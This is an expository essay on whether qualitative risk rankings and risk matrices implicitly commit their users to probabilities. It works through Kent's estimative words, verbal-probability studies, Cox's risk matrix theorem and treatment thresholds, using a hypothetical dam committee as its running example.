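# The argument that qualitative risk rankings already contain probabilities

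## The charge of false precision and the reply to it

A qualitative risk ranking orders dangers by words, colours or scores, without stating how probable any of them is. Many governments, companies and intelligence agencies rank rare or unprecedented dangers this way, and many of the people who do so think it is the honest choice. They argue that when evidence is thin, a numerical probability would be false precision, meaning a figure more exact than the evidence supports. Advocates of numbers reply that the rankings still contain hidden probabilities. The dispute is old in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and it has since spread to catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence.

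Suppose a regional emergency committee has a list of six dangers and enough money to deal with three. One is the collapse of a dam above the main town. Engineers have mapped the land that would flood and put the damage at £2 billion, a figure the committee accepts. Then a member asks how probable a collapse is. The chair declines to answer, saying that the dam has stood for fifty years, nobody has built another quite like it, and any percentage would be made up. The committee writes "unlikely, severe" beside the dam and ranks it fourth for funding, just below a chemical leak at the port, which it rates "possible, moderate" and expects to cost £40 million. The dam gets nothing, and the committee believes it has kept guesses about probability out of the decision.

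### Scales, probabilities and expected loss

"Unlikely" and "severe" are values on ordinal scales, which give only order. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the standard account, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales by how they can be renumbered without losing information and held that people should use only statistics that remain valid after such changes. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order, so a committee may code "minor, moderate, severe" as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 50, and the gaps and ratios between the codes mean nothing. A ratio scale such as length allows only a change of unit, which preserves ratios, so a beam twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Probabilities also have meaningful ratios, so a 2% chance is twice a 1% chance, but "possible" is not any multiple of "unlikely".

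A risk matrix is the usual way to combine two ordinal scales. It is a grid of likelihood and severity categories with a risk rating in each cell. Some users number the categories and multiply. A danger with likelihood 1 and severity 3 then scores 3 and ranks below a danger with 2 on both scales, which scores 4. If they number the top severity 5 instead of 3, which is just as legitimate, the first danger scores 5 and ranks higher. This is one of many kinds of matrix error, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems.

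"Probability" has two common meanings. A frequency is a proportion in a long run of similar cases, such as the share of earth dams that fail in a typical year. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, such as how strongly an engineer believes that a particular dam will fail next year. For events without precedent, a credence is often all anyone can offer. A credence also differs from confidence in the grounds for it. In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that someone may be highly confident in giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but have almost no confidence in giving a 50% chance to a candidate in an election she has not followed.

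Expected loss joins the two halves of a risk: it is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. It needs ratio scales for both, and it is where the committee's trouble starts. If the committee ranks dangers by expected loss, putting the dam below the leak means that

p(dam) × £2 billion < p(leak) × £40 million,

and so p(dam) is less than one-fiftieth of p(leak). Were the leak a 1-in-100 event each year, the dam would have to be safer than 1 in 5,000. Nobody on the committee said anything of the kind, and several members might be startled to hear it.

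### What is wrong with a number

The simplest objection is that a figure for the dam would be more exact than the evidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, quotes a version of it from Mark Lowenthal's leading textbook on intelligence. Lowenthal warns that numerical probabilities risk conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction, and concludes that the analyst is back to "gut feeling". In January 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates of the American intelligence agencies, wrote in the explanatory note to *The Iraq Estimate* that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Earlier, John Stuart Mill thought probability assessments worthless unless they rested on large amounts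 of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some future events that "we simply do not know".

The charge of false precision is strongest as a point about communication. An analyst who writes "1 in 5,000" rather than "unlikely" suggests to readers that she can distinguish that probability from 1 in 4,000. A bare percentage also does not show how solid its basis is. An analyst might give 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election she has not followed.

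But the National Intelligence Council's note supports the charge of false precision less than its famous phrase suggests. In the sentence just before that phrase, the Council says its judgements of likelihood reflect the agencies' "sense of the probability" of an event, and a few lines later it defines "likely" as a greater than even chance. So the Council admits that it has probabilities but doesn't publish them. It claims to be unable to assess likelihood only when it uses the words "may be" and "suggest", because the information is missing or too sketchy. The chair of the dam committee would like to make the same claim, but he can't, because he let "unlikely" into the minutes, and that word is a judgement of likelihood.

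A different complaint is that nobody can check the number. If an analyst gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, Friedman asks whether she was wrong or just unlucky. Answering takes a large store of comparable forecasts, which he concedes would be hard to collect in most areas of foreign policy. The forum post *Risk and uncertainty* quotes the view that "no objective basis exists" for judging subjective estimates about situations too unusual to group with others. Even a long record without a collapse helps little in the case of the dam. The dam had about a 90% chance of surviving its first fifty years if the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 500, and about a 99% chance if it is 1 in 5,000. The two estimates differ tenfold, but the record hardly favours one over the other.

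Critics also worry about how decision-makers will use the analyst's number. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" thesis and distinguish several harms it could involve. A decision-maker who mistakes a number for science may become more willing to act, as a jury might convict on a high probability without asking how reliable the evidence is. He may instead give the analyst's opinion too much weight, whether it favors the project or opposes it. Or he may stop looking for more information because the question seems settled. The last is the obvious danger for the dam, where the sensible next step is probably an inspection. The illusions of rigor complaint does not depend on the critics' other two, because even a well-founded estimate can mislead a reader who treats it as a measurement.

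### The reply

Jack Jones, who created a method for quantifying cyber risk called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), gives the most compact version of the reply. The FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?* argues that managers with limited resources must set priorities, which requires comparing risks, and that comparison always involves some kind of measurement. It accepts the critics' point that hard data are lacking, but says this "applies equally to qualitative measurements". In *What Do Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Measurements Have in Common?*, Jones argues that when somebody calls a risk "high" rather than "medium", the choice must rest on something unless it was random, if only on rough private estimates of likelihood and impact. His *The Quality of Qualitative Risk Measurement (Continued)* adds that a properly defined rating scale is simply a quantitative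 scale "parsed into ordinal categories".

The argument relies heavily on the term "measurement", which it takes from Douglas Hubbard, author of *How to Measure Anything*, for whom the purpose of measurement is to reduce uncertainty. (*Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, a long chapter in Hubbard and Richard Seiersen's book on cybersecurity, also answers objections to quantitative methods.) By that standard, "medium risk" is already a measurement, since it rules out high and low. But a place in the middle category is not yet a probability, so someone can agree that measurement is unavoidable without agreeing to anything about likelihoods.

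Friedman argues that nobody can support a decision to act without believing that its chances of success are large enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. Suppose an action costs C whether or not it works and brings a benefit B if it does. Anyone who supports it on those grounds believes that p × B > C, where p is the chance of success, or equivalently that p is greater than C/B. A minister who backs a £10 million operation for the sake of a £40 million benefit has put its chance of success above one in four. Her choice contains an implicit probability, meaning a probability, or a limit on one, to which a choice commits someone who never stated it. Here it is only a loose lower limit, since she may privately think the chance is 30% or 95%.

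Friedman's second argument is against those he calls agnostics, who think assessments of uncertainty in world politics are too unreliable to be useful. If nobody can say anything about the likely results of a policy, nobody can say that one policy has a better chance of success than another, and most policy debate becomes pointless. Few agnostics want to go that far. The book's chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics* argues that anyone who grants that subjective judgements contain some insight can always express that insight clearly, including as numerical percentages.

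The forum post *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* makes the same case by comparing probability with temperature. A person in a room may not know whether it is 21, 22 or 23 degrees and still be very sure that it is not 15. This answers the first complaint well, because an estimate can be numerical without being exact, as in "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000". *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* reports that Jones himself told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy.

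The reply is weaker against the other complaints. The point that missing data "applies equally" to words and numbers shows only that the committee's "unlikely" is as poorly founded as a guessed percentage. It leaves open which of the two does less harm in a written assessment. Lowenthal could accept the whole argument and still warn about what the client would read into the figure.

### Four claims inside the reply

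Its defenders usually present the reply as one thought. It contains at least four claims, and they need different kinds of support.

1. A ranking that people use for decisions commits them to comparisons of probability.
2. Somebody can recover those comparisons from the ranking.
3. Consistency requires the comparisons to fit a probability function, meaning an assignment of numbers to events that obeys the rules of probability.
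4. Stating the probabilities improves decisions.

If the committee ranks by expected loss, its ranking of the dam commits it to the view that a collapse is less than one-fiftieth as probable as a leak. If it put the dam fourth because repairs would use up the whole budget, the ranking implies nothing about the odds. An outsider who wants to recover the comparison must know both what the committee was ranking by and how large the losses would be; minutes that record only "unlikely, severe, fourth" are not enough. Whether consistent comparisons must fit a probability function is a mathematical question. A member who thinks a collapse caused by an earthquake is more probable than a collapse from any cause holds a ranking that no probability function can match. It is less clear whether avoiding such errors guarantees a match.

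The last claim is an empirical one about people and institutions, and it can be false even if the first three are true. The committee might hold a coherent credence of 1 in 6,000, and an outsider might estimate it closely, yet the members might still decide worse once they saw the figure, because they argued about the digit or cancelled the inspection. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* makes roughly this argument: even where subjective probabilities are well defined, assigning one can damage a person's thinking, for instance by making them overconfident in the model behind it. Practitioners give similar advice from experience. *Quantitative Risk Revisited*, a piece for people who run security teams, grants that risk labels have problems and that numbers have advantages, but recommends against trying numbers at first. In The Cipher Brief, an intelligence practitioner contends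 that demanding precision to five percentage points is likely to make the result less accurate.

Friedman recounts two episodes that give conflicting evidence on whether numbers help. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later put the Chiefs' view at about three in ten. Kennedy took it for an endorsement, so a number would have helped. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how probable it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and the teams assigned to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and the director of national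 intelligence, James Clapper, later called such percentages "not particularly meaningful". Friedman blames a poor grasp of what the figures meant and how to use them, and he may well be right. But the advisers had stated their credences, and the president did not think himself better informed.

Friedman and his co-authors later ran experiments because single episodes cannot show how numbers affect decisions in general. The fourth claim also does not depend on the other three. A committee that ranked purely by the cost of repairs, with no hidden view about the dam, might still choose better after trying to estimate the odds.

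## The numbers inside rating words and risk matrices

Friedman's account of the Bay of Pigs suggests that "fair chance" meant about 30% and that Kennedy could have learned this by asking, but the document containing the phrase is more complicated. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro. They gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success, called the personnel and plans for logistics "marginal at best", and said that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" only in the last of seventeen conclusions. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* makes that chance conditional on significant local support developing within the first two days. The Chiefs were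 also assessing a landing at Trinidad, but the exiles eventually landed elsewhere.

"30%" could have meant the chance that Castro fell, or the chance that he fell given an early uprising. If the Chiefs meant the second, and thought an uprising had one chance in three, the plan's overall chance was about 10%, assuming it had no chance without an uprising. A president who heard "30%" would still have had to ask which of these it meant, because a probability applies to a definite event. A phrase like "fair chance" can leave both the event and the odds vague.

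### Kent's attempt to fix the words

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an earlier misunderstanding at the CIA. In March 1951 a national estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

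Every member could give odds when asked, which supports Jones and Friedman. But their odds differed, and a reader of the published sentence alone could have inferred only "between 20% and 80%". Because they shared the same wording, the Board's members had also not realised that they disagreed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to repair the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven expressions, but gave up because the evidence could not justify such sharp distinctions and the words could not have conveyed them anyway. They then divided the numbers into five bands and chose a word for each. The table compares their bands with those of a later American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, as reproduced in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

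| Expression | Kent's chart | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | no separate band | 80–95% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | no separate band | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

A dictionary like this lets an outsider recover a range from a word if the writer and the reader both follow it, but it isn't evidence that the word had that range beforehand. Kent and Foster chose their numbers, and other institutions have chosen different ones. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO. An event with a 58% chance is therefore "likely" for an American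 intelligence analyst but not under any of these three scales.

Kent left "possible" off the chart. He reserved it for something that is neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate, and he wanted nobody to modify it with "serious" or "distinct". This bears on the claim that rankings commit their users to comparisons of probability, because an analyst can honestly list a danger as "possible" while saying almost nothing about its likelihood. The dam committee rated its chemical leak "possible". In Kent's vocabulary that rating gives no odds, though he admitted that in ordinary speech the word often means a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%.

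Kent also noticed that the stakes change how people read a word. If something important has a 30% chance of being true, an analyst who follows the chart will call it "improbable", and he thought this would probably sound much more negative than she intended. The only fix he offered was to use more words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the whole project. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision", even though he was proposing only a tidier set of words. Kent deplored the poets' attitude but conceded that many readers would miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer worked at it.

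### What readers take the words to mean

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, printed directly after Kent's essay, reports Wark's survey of how far people agreed on what such expressions mean. He asked 240 intelligence analysts to put percentages on 41 expressions, and sent a simplified questionnaire to policy staffs, from which 63 officers replied. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Sixteen expressions met this standard, including "probably", which 90% of analysts placed within ten points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, and the analysts' answers clustered around two different values. Policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among the analysts who wrote the term and 80% among the officers who read it.

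Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression. Wark concluded that the vast majority of the intelligence community thought it legitimate to treat such words as quantities. This supports the idea that people have numbers in mind, but the survey had two weaknesses on this question. Wark suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the form. He also recorded any range as its average, so he entered 50% for a respondent who shared Kent's view that "possible" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. The most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, and the table doesn't show how many of those respondents meant an even chance and how many meant that they had no idea.

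The IPCC publishes a table that translates its probability words into numbers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assign numbers to the terms. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when the readers had the table. Budescu (2016) told an IPCC meeting that in every sample the public read the terms as much closer to 50% than the scientists intended. In one study by his group, the average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", although the IPCC defines them as below 33% and above 66%.

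EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this literature and reports that people's answers sometimes reversed the order of the terms. This is a worse problem for qualitative ratings than a wide spread of answers. Defenders of these ratings usually concede that they carry no information about size and claim only that they keep dangers in order, which requires readers to agree on which word is higher.

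*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger test with intelligence reports. In it, 924 members of the public read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability that the writers might have meant. One group saw only the words. Another saw the Directive 203 range in brackets after each word. Two more groups could see the ranges by clicking on a link or hovering over the word, but only about half of these participants reported or showed any sign of doing so. Participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32% with words alone and 66% with the ranges in brackets. Best estimates varied more for negative words than for positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

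Mandel and Irwin objected that this overlap score was too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60 because her range is narrower than the official 55–80%, even though it lies entirely within it. When they rescored the data without that penalty, average agreement rose to 51% with words alone and 82% with the numbers in brackets. Printing the numbers helped about as much as before, and when readers saw only the word, on average about half of their range still fell outside the official one.

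The evidence suggests that a rating word, even when one person uses it about one kind of event, stands for a range of probabilities, and that the range changes with the speaker, the reader and the subject. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes several reviews which found that each person interprets these words fairly consistently, but that people differ substantially from one another. Other studies dispute even the individual consistency, because people read the same word differently depending on context, such as how common they think the event is. Wintle and colleagues add that interpretations also shift with the severity of the outcome, and that weather forecasters trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases are just as variable when the context changes. If the person who chose a word had a single number in mind, someone has to ask her for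 it.

The effect of severity on likelihood ratings is a particular problem for a risk matrix, which puts likelihood and severity on separate axes. If a rater moves a danger up from "unlikely" to "possible" because it would be terrible, severity counts twice, once on its own axis and once in the likelihood rating.

The dam committee's minutes show how misleading it can be to interpret one group's rating words using another's definitions. Directive 203, the American standard, defines "unlikely" as 20–45%. Even at 20%, the dam's expected loss would be £400 million, ten times the cost of a chemical leak that was certain to happen. Yet the committee ranked the leak higher. If it was ranking by expected loss, its "unlikely" must have meant less than 2%, which the standard calls "almost no chance". If the leak had a 1-in-100 chance, "unlikely" would have to mean less than 1 in 5,000, which is below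 the standard's lowest range. The standard was written for political and military forecasts and has no word for the probabilities that matter most with rare disasters.

### Multiplying the labels

Some matrices deal with small probabilities by printing a numerical band beside each likelihood category. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the one in the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats. It has five likelihood categories: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before. The impact scale is only ordinal. Anyone can read the likelihoods off this grid, but the labels 1 to 5 that the 2017 edition put on its axes cause trouble.

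Anyone who multiplies such labels to get a risk score treats likelihood 4 as twice likelihood 2, but on the Register's bands it is 25 times as high. Suppose the emergency committee adopts these bands and assumes that severity rises tenfold with each step, so that severity 3 is £10 million and severity 5 is £1 billion. The committee then rates an explosion at the refinery and a flood on the river.

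| | Likelihood | Severity | Product of scores | Expected loss, at the bottom of the likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery explosion | 2 (0.2–1%) | 5 (£1 billion) | 10 | £2 million |
| River flood | 4 (5–25%) | 3 (£10 million) | 12 | £500,000 |

The scores rank the flood first, but the explosion has four times the expected loss. Each step multiplies likelihood by five or severity by ten. The flood is two steps higher in likelihood, so it is 25 times as likely, but the explosion is two steps higher in severity, so it is 100 times as severe. Dividing 100 by 25 gives the factor of four.

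Adding would have worked better, because labels that rise by one each time the underlying quantity is multiplied by a constant are logarithms in disguise. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(p × s) = log p + log s.

A likelihood score L therefore contributes L × log 5 to the logarithm of expected loss, and a severity score S contributes S × log 10. In base 10 those weights are about 0.7 and 1, so the committee can rank its dangers by

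0.7 × L + S.

The explosion gets 6.4 and the flood 5.8. The gap of 0.6 is the base-10 logarithm of 4, so this method recovers the size of the difference as well as its direction. Numbering the categories from 0 instead of 1 doesn't affect the comparison, because it shifts every total by the same amount, but it can reverse the order when the scores are multiplied.

Unweighted addition gives both dangers 7 because it treats a step of severity as equal to a step of likelihood, which here is a factor of five. To choose better weights, the committee has to decide how many times worse "catastrophic" is than "significant", a judgement many users of ordinal scales hope to avoid. The weighted sum also doesn't remove the error caused by the bands themselves. If the flood has a 24% chance and the explosion 0.2%, the flood's expected loss is £2.4 million and the explosion's is £2 million, so the flood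 should come first after all.

Experienced readers may look past the labels and keep the real bands in mind, but Sutherland and colleagues tested the general public, in two randomised experiments based on the Register's likelihood bands. In the first, 1,426 people in the UK compared hypothetical flood risks using one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text. On 18 harder questions, which required understanding how unevenly the scales rise, readers of the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and readers of the text 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only readers of the matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did better than readers of the text, and the difference was small.

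The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the axis labels. Some people saw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Both groups could see the percentage bands, and the researchers told both that each level stood for a magnitude five times greater than the one before. People with the 1-to-5 labels still did worse, averaging 7.61 out of 18 compared with 10.39 for people with the 1-to-625 labels. Part of the gain might have been trivial, because some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could nearly read the answer off the 1-to-625 labels. But the advantage remained large when the researchers removed those questions.

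Even with the steep labels, participants got barely more than half of the harder questions right. Most of them were not professionals, and specialists who use a matrix every week may do better. But Sutherland and colleagues also cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes and only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes.

### What a colour boundary assumes

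A committee that ranks dangers by the colour of their cells does no arithmetic, but it still makes assumptions about likelihood and severity. Suppose it colours the flood's cell red and the explosion's amber, and red means a greater expected loss. The explosion is 25 times less likely than the flood, comparing corresponding points in the two likelihood bands, so the committee must think "catastrophic" is less than 25 times as bad as "moderate". By its own figures, it is 100 times as bad. Every boundary between colours implies how much extra severity makes up for a lower likelihood. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, remarks that people typically construct these grids in an intuitive but arbitrary way.

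People may not want to rank risks by expected loss. In both flood experiments, participants choosing between equally expensive measures slightly preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood. In the second experiment, one step down either scale meant a fivefold reduction, so both measures reduced expected loss equally. If we assumed that people were minimising expected loss, the probabilities we inferred from such choices would be slightly wrong.

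In the 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which Eight to Late explains, the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out which colourings of a matrix can agree with numerical risk. Cox lets likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product. Points with equal risk then lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a lower likelihood needs a higher severity to give the same product. The edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal, so they can't follow the curve. Cox still requires a matrix to meet three conditions.

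- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line along which likelihood and severity both rise, and which starts in a green cell and ends in a red one, must pass through some other colour on the way. Otherwise a tiny change could take a danger from the lowest rating to the highest.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can manage this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green and lets the colours in between absorb the errors.

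Weak consistency alone rules out any red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose a three-by-three grid has boundaries at one-third and two-thirds on each scale, and its top middle cell is green and its top right cell red. A hazard with likelihood 0.99 and severity 0.66 falls in the green cell, yet its risk of 0.65 is higher than the 0.46 of a hazard in the red cell with 0.68 on both scales. The same thing happens along any shared edge, because curves of equal risk cross the edge at a slant, so some points on the green side have a higher risk than some on the red side.

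A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left column. Each cell there contains points with a likelihood or severity of almost zero, and their risk is lower than that of many points in the green bottom left corner. Cox's theorem follows when the other two conditions are added. The whole left column and bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or second row may be red. A three-by-three grid with three colours therefore has only one possible design, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the remaining three. A four-by-four grid also has only one possible design, with four red cells in the top right corner.

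Even this best design guarantees little. Every red danger has a higher risk than every green one, but a yellow danger can have a lower risk than a green one. For example, a nearly certain danger with a severity of 0.33 is green and has a risk of about 0.33, while a danger with 0.34 on both scales is yellow and has a risk of about 0.12.

The theorem also makes the least likely and most severe cell green, and the dam would go in that cell. This is tolerable on Cox's axes, because severity stops at 1 and nothing in the cell can have a risk above one-third. It looks reckless on a scale where severity rises tenfold with each step. The ban on red next to green still holds if the scale changes, since equal-risk lines slope downwards on any axes where likelihood and severity increase. The rule about the bottom row holds only if the axes reach zero. If the lowest likelihood band ran from 0.04% to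 0.2%, a committee could colour the most severe cell in that band red and still satisfy weak consistency.

The Register's lowest band does reach zero, because it covers everything below 0.2%. If the £2 billion dam is in that band and has a 1 in 600 chance of collapse, its expected loss is about £3.3 million, more than the explosion's £2 million. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is £200. The matrix gives the dam the same colour in both cases, even though the expected losses are too different for one colour to suit both.

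### Range compression and bad company

Critics use the term "range compression" for this loss of detail, in which very different risks get the same rating. Even an ordinary cell that spans a fivefold range of likelihood and a tenfold range of severity can hold two dangers whose expected losses differ by a factor of 50. Eight to Late describes ranking two dangers in the same cell without further information as "flipping a coin". Rounding probabilities into word categories can also make forecasts less accurate, an effect researchers have measured separately.

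More categories would reduce the compression, but a matrix could still do worse than picking at random. Cox showed that this can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worse dangers tend to be the less likely ones.

A risk matrix can do worse than a coin toss, which would put two dangers in the right order half the time. Consider a matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5, that rates a danger "low" if likelihood and severity are both below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above it. Suppose also that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every danger on the list. A danger with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is "medium", and its risk, likelihood times severity, is 0.09. A danger with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is "low", but its risk is 0.14. The same happens with every such pair, because when the sum of two numbers is fixed, their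 product is greatest when they are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Every "low" danger has both numbers between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk is above 0.125. Every "medium" danger has one number above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its risk is below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets the order wrong whenever two dangers have different ratings.

Real lists are never this neat, and a matrix that satisfies weak consistency will still keep red risks above green ones, however the risks are distributed. But Eight to Late notes that negative correlations between likelihood and severity are quite common, since many lists mix frequent nuisances with rare disasters. A national list of emergencies roughly fits this pattern, as does the committee's list, which includes the dam and the chemical leak.

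### A tool for discussion

Many people who use matrices would object that they use the grid to start a discussion or make a first sort, never to divide up money. Sutherland and colleagues confirm that risk managers often use a matrix as a prompt to think through what might happen and what could be done about it. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman describes how his crewed spaceflight programme does this. Engineers define five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms, a risk board gathers the data on each danger, and the resulting measures go into the project schedule. Alleman rejects multiplying likelihood by impact because, he says, both are spread over many possible values and are not single numbers. The blog's author agrees, and replies that Cox's results apply to people who define risk by a formula, as many do because the full spread of values is hard to find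 out.

The defence seems right when a grid is used for discussion. If the grid gets the committee arguing about whether the dam belongs in the lowest band, and someone then orders an inspection, the grid has been useful and its scoring errors have done no harm. But this defence weakens the claim that rankings contain probabilities. If nobody acts on a cell, it doesn't commit anyone to a view about expected loss. Only the likelihood band expresses a probability, and on the Register's grid that probability is explicit.

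Sorting is harder to defend. Cox's conditions concern order, not money, so they also apply to a committee that only wants to know which dangers to study first. If it went by colour on the two by two list above, it would study the smaller risks first. A three-colour grid that satisfies weak consistency is safer for a first sort, provided the committee uses it only to separate red from green and re-examines everything yellow.

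In practice, sorting risks is also hard to separate from allocating resources. Eight to Late says that people often use these rankings to prioritise and allocate resources, and Sutherland and colleagues say that the National Risk Register helps guide government decisions. The emergency committee may have ranked the dam fourth only to start a discussion, but it had money for three, so following the ranking would leave the dam unfunded.

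## Working back from priorities and choices to probabilities

If the emergency committee leaves the dam unfunded, it is betting that the dam will stand. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay at home.

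Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes the essay as a proposal for measuring credences empirically. This takes more than one bet. Ramsey begins with a claim, such as that a coin will land heads, that a person thinks is as likely to be true as false and doesn't care about for its own sake. Her choices among bets on the coin show how she values different outcomes relative to one another. He then offers her a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that gives her a good outcome if the train runs and a bad one if it doesn't. He adjusts the middling outcome until she has no preference. If the bad, middling and good outcomes are then worth 0, 30 and 100 to her, her credence that the train will run is 30%.

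An outsider reading the committee's minutes sees only one choice at fixed stakes and has to guess what the members value. At best, he can infer a limit on their probabilities, and only by making some assumptions.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works it out for a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. In his figures, 10% of patients with a clot die soon afterwards without treatment, and 2% die if they take anti-clotting drugs. The drugs also cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who have no clot. Treatment therefore saves 8 in 100 of the people who have a clot and kills 1 in 100 of those who don't. If p is the probability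 of a clot, treating is better when

p × 8 > (1 − p) × 1,

which means when p is greater than one in nine, or about 11%.

A doctor who accepts these figures and prescribes the drugs on this basis must think the chance of a clot is above 11%. She doesn't have to decide whether it is 20% or 70%, because she would prescribe them either way. This gives critics of numbers some support, because a good decision may need only a judgement about whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and a person can make that judgement without having an unstated exact credence.

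The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added a third option, testing, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who can order a risky test has two probability thresholds. She should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. Habbema's example is an X-ray of the veins that settles the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of patients. The thresholds are then 2.5% and 80%, so a doctor who orders the X-ray shows only that she puts the probability of disease between them.

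An immediate prescription implies a probability above 11% if no X-ray is available, but above 80% if the doctor could have ordered one and didn't. An outsider therefore has to know which options a person turned down as well as which one she took. If the dam committee could have ordered a cheap and reliable inspection and didn't, its decision implies a lower probability of collapse than if the only alternative was a full repair.

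But the members may have skipped the inspection because no likely result would have changed their minds. A National Academies report gives the example of an exercise test that would leave a patient's probability of disease at either 98% or 76%. The test is useless to a doctor who would treat the patient at either probability.

### What refusing a safeguard implies

The same reasoning gives a general rule for spending on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the chance p of a loss L. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total of cost and expected loss is C + (1 − r)pL. Someone who only wants to keep this total as low as possible, an expected-loss minimiser, will find the safeguard worth buying when

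C + (1 − r)pL ≤ pL,

which simplifies to

p ≥ C/(rL).

Say a company refuses to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. If the company is minimising expected loss, it must think the chance of the loss is below 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, which is $20 million divided by half of $100 billion. The same calculation applies when somebody goes ahead with a project despite a possible disaster, as an AI company may when it releases a model, but with the benefit of going ahead in place of the safeguard's cost.

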